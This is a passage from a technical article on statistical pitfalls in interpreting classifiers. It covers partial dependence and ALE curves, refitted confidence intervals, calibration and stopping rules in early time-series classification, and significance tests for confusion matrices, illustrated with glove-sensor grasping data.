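| PD, GAM | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
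| ALE, GAM | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| PD, XGBoost | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| ALE, XGBoost | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

For XGBoost, the PD error is 6 to 17 times the ALE error. The true PD curve here is a straight line with a slope of 1, and a squared error of 0.30 means the estimate is typically off by about 0.55. Nearly all of the squared error is bias. The variance on held-out data is only 0.012, so 30 such studies would produce similar curves with much the same errors.

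This can happen because some combinations of feature values are almost absent from the data. The formula gives 0 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, but with a correlation of 0.9 there are practically no cases near that point. A tree has to base its prediction there on cases that are similar in one feature, such as those near (2, 2), where the formula gives 8, or near (−2, −2), where it gives 4. The GAM avoids this problem because its smooth surfaces can represent the formula well and extend sensibly beyond the data. This fits the earlier argument that PD suits models that are right everywhere.

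More data reduced the error of ALE far more than that of PD. Increasing the number of cases from 1,250 to 10,000 cut XGBoost's ALE error on held-out data by 89%, to 0.005, but its PD error by only 40%, to 0.180. The model with better predictions did not always have the more accurate PD curve. With 10,000 cases, the overfitted XGBoost had a smaller PD error than the tuned one for x₁ (0.103 against 0.180), but a larger one for x₂ (0.270 against 0.123).

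Heiß and colleagues compare each method with its own true curve, so these scores do not show which curve an analyst should want. The true ALE curve for x₁ is x₁ + 0.45·x₁², up to a constant. It bends because cases with a high x₁ also tend to have a high x₂, and Grömping considers this behaviour a defect. XGBoost's ALE curve estimated that bent curve accurately, but neither method produced the straight line.

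Hooker and colleagues simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with no interactions. The features x₁ to x₅ each have a weight of 1, x₆ has no effect, and the other four have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x₁ and x₂ are correlated. The researchers trained forests, small neural networks and linear models 50 times, each time on 2,000 cases, and ranked the features by permutation importance, the increase in error after shuffling one feature's values among the cases.

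When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the correct order. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same weight, and often above x₉, whose weight is 1.2. In a variant of the experiment, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong.

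The PD curves in this experiment gave less cause for concern than the rankings. When the features were correlated, the forests' average curve for x₁ was somewhat less flattened at the ends, and the networks' curves varied more between repetitions. One likely reason is that the features' effects add up, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, their true contribution is 1. A tree may instead use a contribution of 2 from cases where both features are high, or 0 from cases where both are low, and the average is about right. In the correlated setting of Heiß and colleagues, the corresponding values of 8 and 4 are both too high, so the errors don't cancel.

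Forests and networks also make different kinds of error far from the training data. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data in which only x₁ mattered and found that the networks' predictions disagreed more at points further from the training cases. Refitting would reveal this kind of error but not a forest's, because a forest's predictions there are biased in a consistent direction.

For ranking features, Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or replacing its values with ones that are plausible given the other features. These scores avoid the extrapolation but measure something different. For a linear model, they show that the expected score reflects only the part of a feature that the others cannot predict. At a correlation of 0.9, that part is about a fifth of the feature's variance, so x₁ scores about a fifth of what it would with the same weight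 if it were independent.

They find no equally simple replacement for the PD plot. One option is to draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible for that case. Averaging only the solid parts would wrongly attribute to x₁ changes that come from x₂.

### Training data, held-out data and cross-validation

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute PD curves from training data or held-out data. Training data are more plentiful, but some analysts worry that the curve will reflect the model's overfitting. Held-out data do little to prevent this, because the same overfitted model makes the predictions either way. Accuracy looks too good on training data because it is measured against outcomes the model has already seen, but the PD calculation doesn't use the outcomes.

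Heiß and colleagues compared three procedures. The first trains the model on all n cases and computes the curve on the same cases. The second trains on 80% and computes the curve on the other 20%. The third, five-fold cross-validation, trains five models on 80% of the cases each, computes each model's curve on the remaining 20%, and averages the five curves.

The bias of PD was nearly the same whether it was computed on training data, on held-out data or with cross-validation. For tuned XGBoost with 10,000 cases in the correlated setting, the three values were 0.414, 0.420 and 0.422. Using training data could in theory add bias, but in the simulations the added bias was negligible, even for overfitted models. The number of cases mattered more. For ALE, spreading 250 held-out cases over about 100 intervals leaves two or three in each, which helps to explain why the ALE error for XGBoost in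 the table above is three times as large on held-out data as on training data.

Cross-validation helped most when the model overfitted. On Friedman's function with 1,250 cases, the PD curve for x₁ from an overfitted XGBoost model had a variance of 0.086 on training data, 0.112 on held-out data and 0.046 with cross-validation. For the tuned model, the figures were 0.022, 0.028 and 0.019. In the correlated setting, cross-validation cut the variance of the overfitted model's curve for x₁ from 0.082 on training data to 0.051. It hardly changed the error of the tuned model, which is nearly all bias, because averaging five curves cannot remove a bias they all share.

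Heiß and colleagues conclude that computing these curves on training data is safe and often preferable. They compared whole procedures, so holding out data also left fewer cases for training the model, but analysts face the same trade-off. The first grasping experiment had 1,370 reaches, close to the smaller sample size in the simulations, and its 274 test reaches provide little data for an ALE curve. Accuracy figures and confusion matrices still require data that were not used to train the model.

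### Confidence intervals from refitted models

On Friedman's function, most of the variance in XGBoost's PD curves came from differences between fitted models. Estimation variance, which comes from the choice of cases used to compute the curve, made up only 13% of the total for the overfitted version, even with 250 held-out cases. A band that reflects only this variance would be correct for one fixed model but far too narrow for conclusions about the process that generated the data.

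Molnar and colleagues therefore build intervals by refitting:

1. Draw 63.2% of the cases at random, train a model on them, and compute its PD curve on the others.
2. Repeat this about 15 times and average the curves.
3. At each feature value, compute the variance s² between the curves. The interval is the average ± t·√((1/m + c)·s²), where m is the number of refits, c is the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases, and t is 2.14 for a 95% interval with 15 refits.

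The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average omits c because it assumes that every refit uses new data. Here all refits draw on the same data set, so they are more alike than the formula assumes. Suppose 15 forests give an average probability of 0.60 at some finger distance, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between forests. The interval is 0.60 ± 0.03 without c and 0.60 ± 0.09 with c = 36.8/63.2 = 0.58.

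To test the intervals, Molnar and colleagues simulated two processes, one linear and one not, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain its target in 95% of the repetitions. For the non-linear process with 1,000 cases, the results were:

| Model | Without c | With c | New data for every refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 33% | 81% | 95% |
| Random forest | 36% | 83% | 95% |
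| Single decision tree | 51% | 94% | 95% |

Drawing the training cases with replacement (the bootstrap) gave wider intervals and coverage between 86% and 98% across all settings, so the researchers suggest it to cautious users. The correction is rough, and more refits don't improve it. Beyond about 20 refits, the intervals hardly shrank while coverage kept falling, because extra refits add no information beyond what is already in the data set.

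These percentages refer to the algorithm's average curve over many training samples, not to the true curve. The two coincide only if the algorithm has no bias. For tuned XGBoost in the correlated setting, the PD curves for x₁ varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 0.11, while the bias was about 0.54. An interval of two standard deviations either side would miss the true curve over much of the range, and narrow intervals would make the wrong curve look trustworthy.

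Some models, such as Gaussian processes, provide their own uncertainty estimates, which avoids the need for refitting. In a second experiment, 95% bands for PD based on these estimates contained the true effect only 34% to 71% of the time, compared with 95% to 97% for bands from refits. The linear model had the lowest coverage, but its gap is less serious than it looks. Because the model has no interactions, the uncertainty its own bands omit affects only the height of the curve, not its slope.

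Refitting can also change the plotted curve. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on records of 918 people to predict heart disease, then plotted the average prediction given age (the M-plot from the earlier section). The curve from a single forest had a bump at around age 50. The bump was smoother in the average over 15 forests, so part of it was specific to the single forest. The steep rise in risk at around 55 appeared in both curves.

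### Values that somebody filled in

Incomplete inputs are common in early classification. The grasping study stretched short reaches to fill long windows, and the Greenland lake study filled gaps in its daily records from earlier values. A model trained on such data treats the filled-in values as measurements.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, extended the refitting experiments to missing data. They generated 1,000 cases with moderately correlated features and deleted up to 40% of the values in the affected features. (As printed, their non-linear formula takes the square root of a negative number for about one case in six, so the description is probably missing a step.) They then compared single and multiple imputation. Single imputation fills each gap once, for example with the feature's mean or a forest's prediction. Multiple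 imputation creates many completed data sets with different plausible values, repeats the whole analysis on each, and widens the final interval according to how much the results differ.

The PD curves had very little bias with any of the methods, but the intervals differed. After single imputation, they were too narrow and contained their target too rarely. With multiple imputation, coverage was mostly close to 95%, partly because two errors happened to offset each other. Multiple imputation tends to overstate the variance, while the bootstrap understates it, and Golchian and Wright warn that these errors may not cancel elsewhere. Multiple imputation also takes a lot of computation, since 40 completed data sets with 15 refits each require 600 models for one set of intervals.

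They also removed 40% of the values from measurements of 1,599 red wines and predicted the wines' quality ratings with XGBoost. On the complete data, the PD curve for alcohol rises up to about 12% and then levels off. Multiple imputation nearly reproduced this curve. Filling gaps with the mean distorted it at very low and very high alcohol levels, but the confidence bands were mostly narrower than those from the complete data. Replacing extreme values with the mean makes the data look less variable than they are.

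This applies directly to a glove sensor that drops out for part of a reach, because the finger had a true position that the sensor didn't record. But a reach that ends at step 600 has no true value at step 900, so stretching it is a choice about how to represent the movement. Repeating the analysis with other ways of filling the window would show how much the PD curves depend on that choice. Which reaches end early also depends on the movement, and Golchian and Wright found that coverage could be worse when a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself.

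### From test formulas to finger movements

All these simulations use two to ten features to predict a number. A centred PD curve needs hardly any data when the ICE curves are parallel, but they rarely are for a classifier that predicts probabilities, even if the features add up in log-odds. The grasping forest also had twelve channels that move together, so PD averages over far more empty space than it does with one correlated pair.

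The simulated cases were also independent of one another. In the grasping data, reaches by the same person are similar, so the effective number of cases is smaller than 1,370. The refits would have to leave out all the reaches by some people to show how the curves might change with new users.

None of these simulations used time series. The artificial series in the previous section tested scores for channels and time steps, not curves. A more relevant test would generate finger movements in which, for example, only the opening speed of one finger determines the object. The researcher could train DrCIF on them at several window lengths, then compute separate PD curves for that finger's channel by holding it constant, by shifting it and by scaling its movement. Because the rule is known, the experiment would show which operation recovers the effect of speed and how many reaches it needs.

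## Confidence curves: when a rising probability can be trusted

Every point on a confidence curve, unlike most points on a PD curve, is a prediction from recorded data for a case with a known class, so an analyst can check it against the outcome. The analyst needs many cases to judge the probabilities, because one correct prediction at 0.8 doesn't show whether 0.8 was too high or too low.

### Calibration

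Take 100 test reaches whose most probable class received about 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of these predictions are right. If only 66 are right, the model is overconfident at that level. A reliability diagram repeats the comparison at other levels. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, then plots the share that was right in each bin against the bin's average probability. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. For 200 reaches at one window length, the numbers might be:

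| Average stated probability | Reaches | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 33 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 66 | 0.66 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases: (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.14) / 200 = 0.095. A model with a low value isn't necessarily useful. If eight classes are equally common, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.125 for every reach is perfectly calibrated, but its output is the same for a pen as for a bottle.

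Pooling can hide large errors. Suppose that 100 reaches receive a probability of 0.8 at step 200 and 65 of the predictions are right, while another 100 receive 0.8 at step 380 and 95 are right. Together, 160 of 200 are right, or 80%, so the pooled diagram shows no error. But a system that answers at 0.8 would be wrong about a third of the time at step 200. The same problem arises if 65% of cup predictions and 95% of pen predictions are right. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately for each window length and each class, which takes a lot of data. The first grasping experiment had about 34 test reaches per class. Even if all 34 received 0.8, the share right would have a standard error of 0.07, and splitting them into several bins would leave only a handful in each.

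A forest's vote share is not necessarily calibrated, because it measures how much the trees agree, not how often they are right. One remedy is Platt scaling, which uses held-out cases to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. Renault and colleagues applied it to the classifier at every time step in their benchmark, because separately trained classifiers may produce scores that are not comparable, while most stopping rules use the same settings throughout. Without calibration, a plain probability threshold performed significantly worse in a comparison that penalized errors more heavily than delay.

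### Jumps that come from the trees

Because DrCIF builds its trees at random, a forest is like a sample from a much larger set of possible trees. Suppose half of that larger set would vote for "cup". In a forest of 200 trees, the vote share then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or seven votes. The next window length has its own forest, so the difference between two neighbouring points has a standard error of 0.035 × √2 = 0.05. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 could come from the draw of trees alone. The error is smaller for one-sided votes (0.021 at a share of 0.9) and for larger forests (0.022 with 500 trees at a share of 0.5).

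Near ties are even less stable. In the example from the first section, "cup" led "bottle" by 0.45 to 0.43 at step 20. With 200 trees, that is a lead of four votes with a standard error of about 13, so a new random seed could easily reverse it. The l_cup reach whose prediction switched from bottle to cup and back, without any class ever scoring high, may have been a near tie. Growing more trees reduces this noise, but not the variation that would come from training on a different set of reaches.

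A single model that updates its prediction step by step has no such noise between points. A recurrent network, for example, carries a running summary of the series forward and applies the same learned weights at every step. However, its errors also carry forward, and its probability may rise smoothly for the wrong class. Another way to avoid retraining is to use a model like the one in *TIMEE* (Küken, Hoo and colleagues, 2026), which was trained entirely on artificial series. It receives labelled examples together with a new series and classifies that series in one pass. The training series ranged from 16 to 1,024 steps, so an analyst could in principle use the same weights for every window, although Küken and colleagues designed the model for complete series.

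Exact probabilities from any kind of model would also stay the same on average as a reach continues. Among all reaches with a probability of 0.6 for "cup" at step 200, the average at step 220 would still be 0.6. Individual curves would rise or fall, but the earlier probability should already include any rise that was predictable on average. If the average moves to 0.7, the probabilities at step 200, step 220 or both are wrong.

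### Stopping rules

A system that acts on a confidence curve needs a rule for when to answer. The simplest rule is to answer when the probability first crosses a threshold. Renault and colleagues also describe a rule that combines the highest probability, its lead over the second-highest and the time elapsed, with weights learned from training data.

Other rules wait for agreement. In *TEASER* (2019), a second model at each checkpoint judges whether the current prediction resembles earlier correct ones, and the system answers after a set number of consecutive approvals. Cost-based rules instead compare answering now with waiting. Let α be the cost of an error and 1 − α the cost of waiting for the complete series. A reach might offer these prospects:

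| Answer after | Expected chance of being right | Cost if α = 0.8 | Cost if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the series | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.275 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.325 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.425 |

The first cost is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.29. With α = 0.8, the cost is lower if the classifier waits until half the series has arrived, and with α = 0.5, it is lower if the classifier answers at once. The Economy method estimates these costs for all remaining time steps and answers when the current cost is the lowest. Calimera directly predicts how much waiting would reduce the cost. Both methods depend on the probabilities being right, and Calimera also did significantly worse without calibration.

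The more often a system checks its confidence, the more chances it has to answer too early. A glove system with a window every 10 steps up to step 380 checks 38 times. If "bottle" has an underlying vote share of 0.50 throughout and the threshold is 0.60, one forest of 200 trees reaches the threshold by chance about 0.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 38 forests does so is about 10%. Requiring two consecutive crossings cuts this to about 0.03%, because each forest draws its own trees. This requirement helps much less when the movement itself is misleading. If somebody opens the hand at first as if to take a bottle, neighbouring windows contain nearly the same data, so their predictions are likely to be wrong together.

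Calibration at every window length does not guarantee that the system's answers are accurate either. Suppose that at step 200, 100 reaches have a probability of 0.8, and 80 of the predictions are right. Sixty of these reaches had crossed the threshold earlier, and 54 of their predictions are right. The other 40 have only just crossed, and 26 of theirs are right. A system that answers at the first crossing is then right on only 65% of the reaches it decides at step 200, even though the model for that step is perfectly calibrated at 0.8. Accuracy should therefore be measured on the answers the system gives, at the moment it gives them.

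Wald's sequential test, a statistical method from the 1940s, accounts for repeated checking by deriving its two thresholds from the error rates the user will accept. The test assumes independent measurements, as Renault and colleagues point out, but successive finger positions depend strongly on one another. Some recent methods compute a separate threshold for every time step to keep errors below a chosen limit.

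Most methods also apply one stopping policy to all classes, which Hossain and Gani criticise. In the grasping data, pens became recognisable long before cups, so separate thresholds would let the system identify pens early without deciding too soon on cups.

### Benchmarks of early classifiers

Tai, Wu and Tseng (2026), in *FETERS*, compared five early classifiers on 69 public data sets. Their own method, FETERS, does not look at individual confidence curves to decide when to answer. It tries windows of 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the series on the training data, and picks the one with the highest value of

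accuracy × (1 − 0.95·rᵖ)

where r is the fraction of the series and p sets how heavily delay counts. Every series in that data set then gets its answer at the same point. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the unused share of the series, averaged over the data sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of series used | Combined score | Combined score with 5 training examples per class |
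|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLIEST | 34.1% | 6.3% | 0.460 | 0.412 |
| TEASER | 67.1% | 21.2% | 0.689 | 0.592 |
| UTSC | 70.1% | 23.9% | 0.718 | 0.638 |
| Calimera | 70.2% | 17.1% | 0.734 | 0.628 |
| FETERS | 72.5% | 19.7% | 0.749 | 0.679 |

EARLIEST trains a network and its stopping rule together, and UTSC waits until its estimate of uncertainty is low enough. With full training data, the difference between FETERS and Calimera was not statistically significant. With five examples per class, FETERS was significantly better than all four other methods, probably because that is too few to learn a stopping rule from. Answering early reduced accuracy. When Tai and colleagues removed the penalty for delay, FETERS reached 84.3% accuracy but used 70% of each series.

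Adapting to the individual case may still be useful. FETERS also has richer input features than its rivals, including some from a large pretrained forecasting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. Renault and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all the rules the same classifier on 77 data sets. Economy, Calimera, the weighted rule and the plain threshold led at almost every balance between errors and delay. When a missed anomaly was penalized 100 times as heavily as a false alarm and the penalty for delay grew exponentially, Economy did best on one collection of data sets and Calimera on another.

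Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) report in *Alert* that a stopping rule learned by trial and error consistently beat hand-made ones on 30 data sets under similarly uneven penalties. The adaptive stopping rule in *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) had to detect a required share of the positive cases. On three kinds of simulated series, it raised fewer false alarms than a decision at one fixed time. For a new task, a fixed window and a plain threshold are simple baselines, and a more elaborate rule should have to beat both.

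A rule tuned on old data can also go out of date. Renault and Cornuéjols simulated a stream in which the informative part of each series gradually moved from the beginning to the end. A system that learned classification and stopping together accumulated a cost of 16.2, while a system with a separate classifier and stopping rule accumulated 31.9, although both kept learning. When the classes changed repeatedly instead, the separate system did slightly better (30.9 against 33.0).

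### Series that somebody has already cut out

In most benchmarks, every series begins when the event begins, and all have the same length. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, argue that good results on such data do not show how well a classifier will perform on a continuous stream. In speech, for example, a system trained to detect "cat" will respond to the start of "catalog", one trained on "lightweight" to "light", and one trained on "flower" to "flour". They also placed gestures from GunPoint, a popular data set of people drawing a gun or pointing a finger, between long stretches of random data. The early classifier TEASER then produced thousands of false alarms for every correct one.

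Wu and colleagues' second complaint is about benchmark series that were rescaled using values from the whole series. They shifted each GunPoint test series up or down by a small random amount, about as much as tilting the camera by two degrees would. The accuracy of six early classifiers fell from between 87% and 95% to between 59% and 71%.

Some data sets also contain padding, which makes early classification easier. In most of the five-second recordings in GunPoint, which Keogh created, the actors had finished moving one to two seconds before the end. The most informative part, fumbling with the holster, came near the start, so classifying a recording from its first half is not impressive. Wu and colleagues name CricketX, CBF and Trace as similar cases. All four are among Tai and colleagues' 69 data sets, so the low shares in the table partly reflect how people formatted the data.

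Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reply that the task concerns series with a definite beginning and end, and that a system trained on ambiguous openings learns to wait. They add that the value of an early answer depends on how much delay matters. Seconds hardly matter when planning surgery takes days, but half an hour can be critical when starting up a power station. They accept the warning about rescaling but note that many methods do not need to rescale the data. Renault and colleagues later compared nine stopping rules on 35 data sets, both in their original units and in rescaled copies. Only one rule had a lower average cost on the copies, so leaked information does not seem to explain the published rankings, at least with the classifier they used. That classifier differs from the distance-based methods that lost most in Wu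 and colleagues' test.

The reply about ambiguity works only if the training data contain the ambiguous cases. A classifier trained only on "cat" and "dog" can't learn that "cat" may be the start of "catalog", so it may give "cat" a high probability too early. The grasping experiments avoided this problem because a touch sensor marked the start of every reach and every reach ended at a known object. Wu and colleagues accept similar arrangements, such as a game controller with a button that the user presses before a gesture. A glove in everyday use would also record waving and scratching. The probabilities for the eight objects would still add up to 1, so one object could get a high probability during a wave. A classifier for everyday use therefore needs a "none of these" class, and its calibration has to be measured on the continuous stream.

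### Equal confidence, unequal reliability

A classifier can assign the same probability to predictions from very different signals. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Output-Space Calibration*, tested whether information from the signal helps predict which predictions are correct. Their method, SEB-Cal, leaves the classifier and its predictions unchanged. It computes 20 numbers from the frequencies in the signal, such as the energy in each of eight frequency bands and how strongly a few frequencies dominate. A small model combines these numbers with the classifier's confidence to estimate the chance that the prediction is correct. Cenacchi et al. compared SEB-Cal with standard recalibration on eight data sets and eight kinds of classifier. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one.

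| Score | Calibration error | Ranking | Share of errors scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.097 | 0.693 | 12.8% |
| Platt scaling | 0.078 | 0.671 | 22.8% |
| SEB-Cal | 0.077 | 0.779 | 11.8% |
| SEB-Cal, only where it passes a validation check | 0.075 | 0.786 | 9.4% |

Platt scaling lowered the average calibration error but nearly doubled the share of errors with a very high score. For a system that answers once its score reaches 0.9, that share matters more than the average calibration error.

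The evidence for SEB-Cal itself is less consistent. Ranking improved clearly on some data sets, such as FordA (from 0.730 to 0.859), but got worse for six of the eight kinds of classifier. The best of the eight reached 0.733, so the overall 0.779 cannot be an average of these results. Cenacchi and colleagues also removed the frequency bands that their method ranked as most supportive and recomputed the score. The bands' ranks correlated only weakly with the resulting drops (0.059 on average), and on one data set the correlation was strongly negative. SEB-Cal also uses the complete series, so an early classifier would need a version fitted and tested at each window length.

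A low or wrong probability may mean that the model lacks information or that it uses its information badly. In *Inference-Time Decision Calibration for Temporal Classification*, Chagas, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) try to tell these causes apart without retraining the original classifier. They first add scores from a second model that looks at the series at several time resolutions. If this helps, the classifier lacked information. If it doesn't, they fit a formula that reweights both sets of scores and shifts each class's score up or down. An improvement then suggests the information was there but poorly used.

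On five data sets covering share trading, heart recordings and wearable sensors, the extra model helped most with noisy, short-term market data and weaker classifiers. Neither step helped much where accuracy was already close to its maximum. The diagnosis is not certain, because the formula also uses the second model's scores, which may have supplied the useful information. Some versions of the formula are also optimized for the best classifications rather than accurate probabilities. They can improve the classifications without making a confidence of 0.8 correspond to an 80% chance of being correct.

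### Finding the channel behind a rise

Even a perfectly calibrated curve shows only when the models settle on a class, not which feature made them do so. To find out, an analyst can recompute the curve with one channel replaced:

1. Choose a reach and a channel, such as the height difference between thumb and middle finger.
2. Replace that channel with the same channel from another reach, cut to the same window length, and leave the other eleven alone.
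3. Run the model for each window length on the altered reach.
4. Repeat with, say, 20 other reaches as donors, using the same donors at every window length, and average the resulting curves.
5. Subtract the average from the original curve.

For the reach towards a cup, the probabilities of "cup" might be:

| Window length | Original | Middle finger replaced | Little finger replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
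| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Replacing the middle finger's channel removes the rise at step 30, while replacing the little finger's has little effect. The models for 30 and 40 steps therefore depend on the middle finger for this reach. Neither the original confidence curve nor a PD curve averaged over all reaches could show this. Tree noise is less of a problem here than when comparing window lengths, because the same trees vote on the original and the altered reach. If 25% of the trees switch away from "cup" for a given donor and 2% switch to it, the difference of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.033. With two separate forests, the standard error would be about 0.05.

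Using donors from all classes tests whether the channel matters at all, while using donors from reaches towards bottles tests whether it separates cups from bottles. Either way, part of a drop may come from extrapolation, and a small drop may mean only that another finger carries the same information. The analyst can check for this redundancy by replacing both fingers' channels together, preferably from the same donor.

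A variation of the method can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model. The analyst keeps the first 20 steps of every channel and replaces only steps 21 to 30. If the probability of "cup" stays near 0.65, the 30-step model's confidence comes from movements the 20-step model also received. If it falls back to 0.45, the new movements probably account for the rise, although the artificial jump at step 21 could also have lowered the probability. Neither version shows whether a higher or lower middle finger favours "cup". The analyst needs ICE curves for this reach at steps 20 and 30 to see that.

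## Confusion matrices: counts, sampling error and change between models

Eight classes form 28 pairs whose PD curves an analyst could compare, and she could draw confidence curves for hundreds of test reaches. A confusion matrix narrows the choice by counting how often the model mistakes each class for another. Its entries depend only on the true and predicted classes, so it contains no information about features.

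### Choosing a pair of classes

Seven of the eight errors in the small matrix from the first section are confusions between bottles and cups, so the PD curves for those two classes are the ones to compare.

A confusion matrix can't show which feature a model relies on. Two models that classify the same 20 reaches could have the same matrix even if Model A labels a reach "cup" when the gap between thumb and index finger is wide and Model B does so when the hand is tilted.

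| Reaches | Gap | Hand | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cups | wide | tilted | cup | cup |
| 2 cups | wide | level | cup | bottle |
| 2 cups | narrow | tilted | bottle | cup |
| 8 bottles | narrow | level | bottle | bottle |
| 1 bottle | wide | level | cup | bottle |
| 1 bottle | narrow | tilted | bottle | cup |

Both models get 8 of the 10 cups and 9 of the 10 bottles right, so their matrices are identical, but Model A's PD curve is flat for tilt and Model B's is flat for the gap. The matrices also don't show that the models disagree on six reaches. Even if the models agreed on every reach, they could be using different features, since different formulas can give the same predictions when finger measurements are correlated.

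### Probabilities and class frequencies

Because a confusion matrix discards the probabilities, it can make the less useful of two models look better. Suppose one model gives "cup" a probability of 0.51 for each of ten cups, while another gives it 0.99 for nine of them and 0.49 for the tenth, which it calls a bottle. The matrices show 10 and 9 correct. But in a system that answers only when a probability reaches 0.6, the first model would give no answer for any of the cups, and the second would name nine correctly. Averaging the predicted probabilities within each row, instead of counting top predictions, would show the difference (0.51 against 0.94 for "cup").

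The counts also depend on how common each class is in the test set. The grasping study tested nearly equal numbers of every class, but a kitchen might see 90 reaches for cups and 10 for bottles. If the model from the first section kept its error rates, the result would be:

| True class | Predicted bottle | Predicted cup |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle (10) | 7 | 3 |
| Cup (90) | 36 | 54 |

Only 7 of the 43 "bottle" predictions are now right, or 16%, compared with 64% in the balanced test. The model hasn't changed.

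Dividing each row by its total removes this effect, and both tables then show that the model recognises 70% of bottles and 60% of cups. Dividing each column by its total gives the share of predictions of each class that were right. Users of the system will experience the same share only if the test set has the same mix of objects as everyday use. *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices* (2025) describes row normalisation as approximating a balanced test set, and column normalisation as approximating a model that predicts every class equally often.

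The paper also discusses bi-normalisation, which rescales the matrix until every row and every column adds up to 1. For bottles and cups, this gives 0.65 on the diagonal and 0.35 off it, in both the balanced test and the kitchen. The result measures how well the model separates the two classes, but it no longer shows that the model makes more mistakes on cups than on bottles. None of these percentages shows the number of cases. Two errors in three cases and 200 in 300 both appear as 67%, so the raw counts belong next to the percentages.

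### Intervals for class accuracies

A class accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test cases. The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), has an obvious fault: when the model gets everything right, p is 1 and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with known true accuracies. Even with 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With z = 1.96 for 95%, Wilson's interval is:

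centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For 34 correct out of 46, p is 0.739, and the interval has a centre of 0.721 and a half-width of 0.123. The table applies the formula to four results from the third grasping experiment.

| Right out of 46 | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (l_dice, 360 steps) | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| 46 (l_dice, 640 steps) | 100% | 92% to 100% |
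| 40 (r_plank, 360 steps) | 87% | 74% to 94% |
| 41 (r_plank, 640 steps) | 89% | 77% to 95% |

The improvement for the dice is clear, because the two intervals do not overlap. The extra plank is not evidence of any improvement.

Off-diagonal cells are less certain still, because they hold fewer cases. If a model mistakes 3 of 10 bottles for cups, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from 11% to 60%. In a matrix built from few cases, the pair of classes with the most errors may rank first only by chance.

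### Two models tested on the same reaches

One model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. When both models classify the same reaches, comparing them reach by reach is more sensitive, because a difficult reach tends to be difficult for both. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls a case a fix if the first model gets it wrong and the second gets it right, and a break if the opposite happens. The difference in accuracy is (fixes − breaks)/n.

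McNemar's test asks whether the imbalance between fixes and breaks could be due to chance. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. With d fixes and breaks in total, and m for the smaller of the two numbers, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 · [ C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, m) ] / 2ᵈ

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of d. If fixes and breaks are equal, p is 1. Models A and B above have three of each, so the test finds no difference in accuracy, although the models use different features.

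The exact McNemar test is too cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false-positive rates of several versions of the test for 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts C(d, m)/2ᵈ from the exact p-value when fixes and breaks differ. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The choice can matter in small samples. In one of their examples, 21 children had a breathing test before and after a transplant, and the result changed in one direction for seven children and in the other for one. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.039.

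Two confusion matrices usually do not contain the numbers that McNemar's test needs. In the third grasping experiment, correct predictions for the plank on the left rose from 35 to 41 out of 46 between steps 640 and 1,378. There were six more fixes than breaks, but several combinations fit:

| Reaches both models got right | Fixes | Breaks | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
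| 30 | 11 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The first row would usually count as a significant improvement and the second would not. Only the predictions for individual reaches can settle which is closer to the truth. The dice are an exception. Because the 640-step model got all 46 right, there cannot have been any breaks, so the 12 extra correct predictions are 12 fixes and the exact p-value is 0.0005. (This assumes that both models had the same test reaches, as the study's heatmaps imply.)

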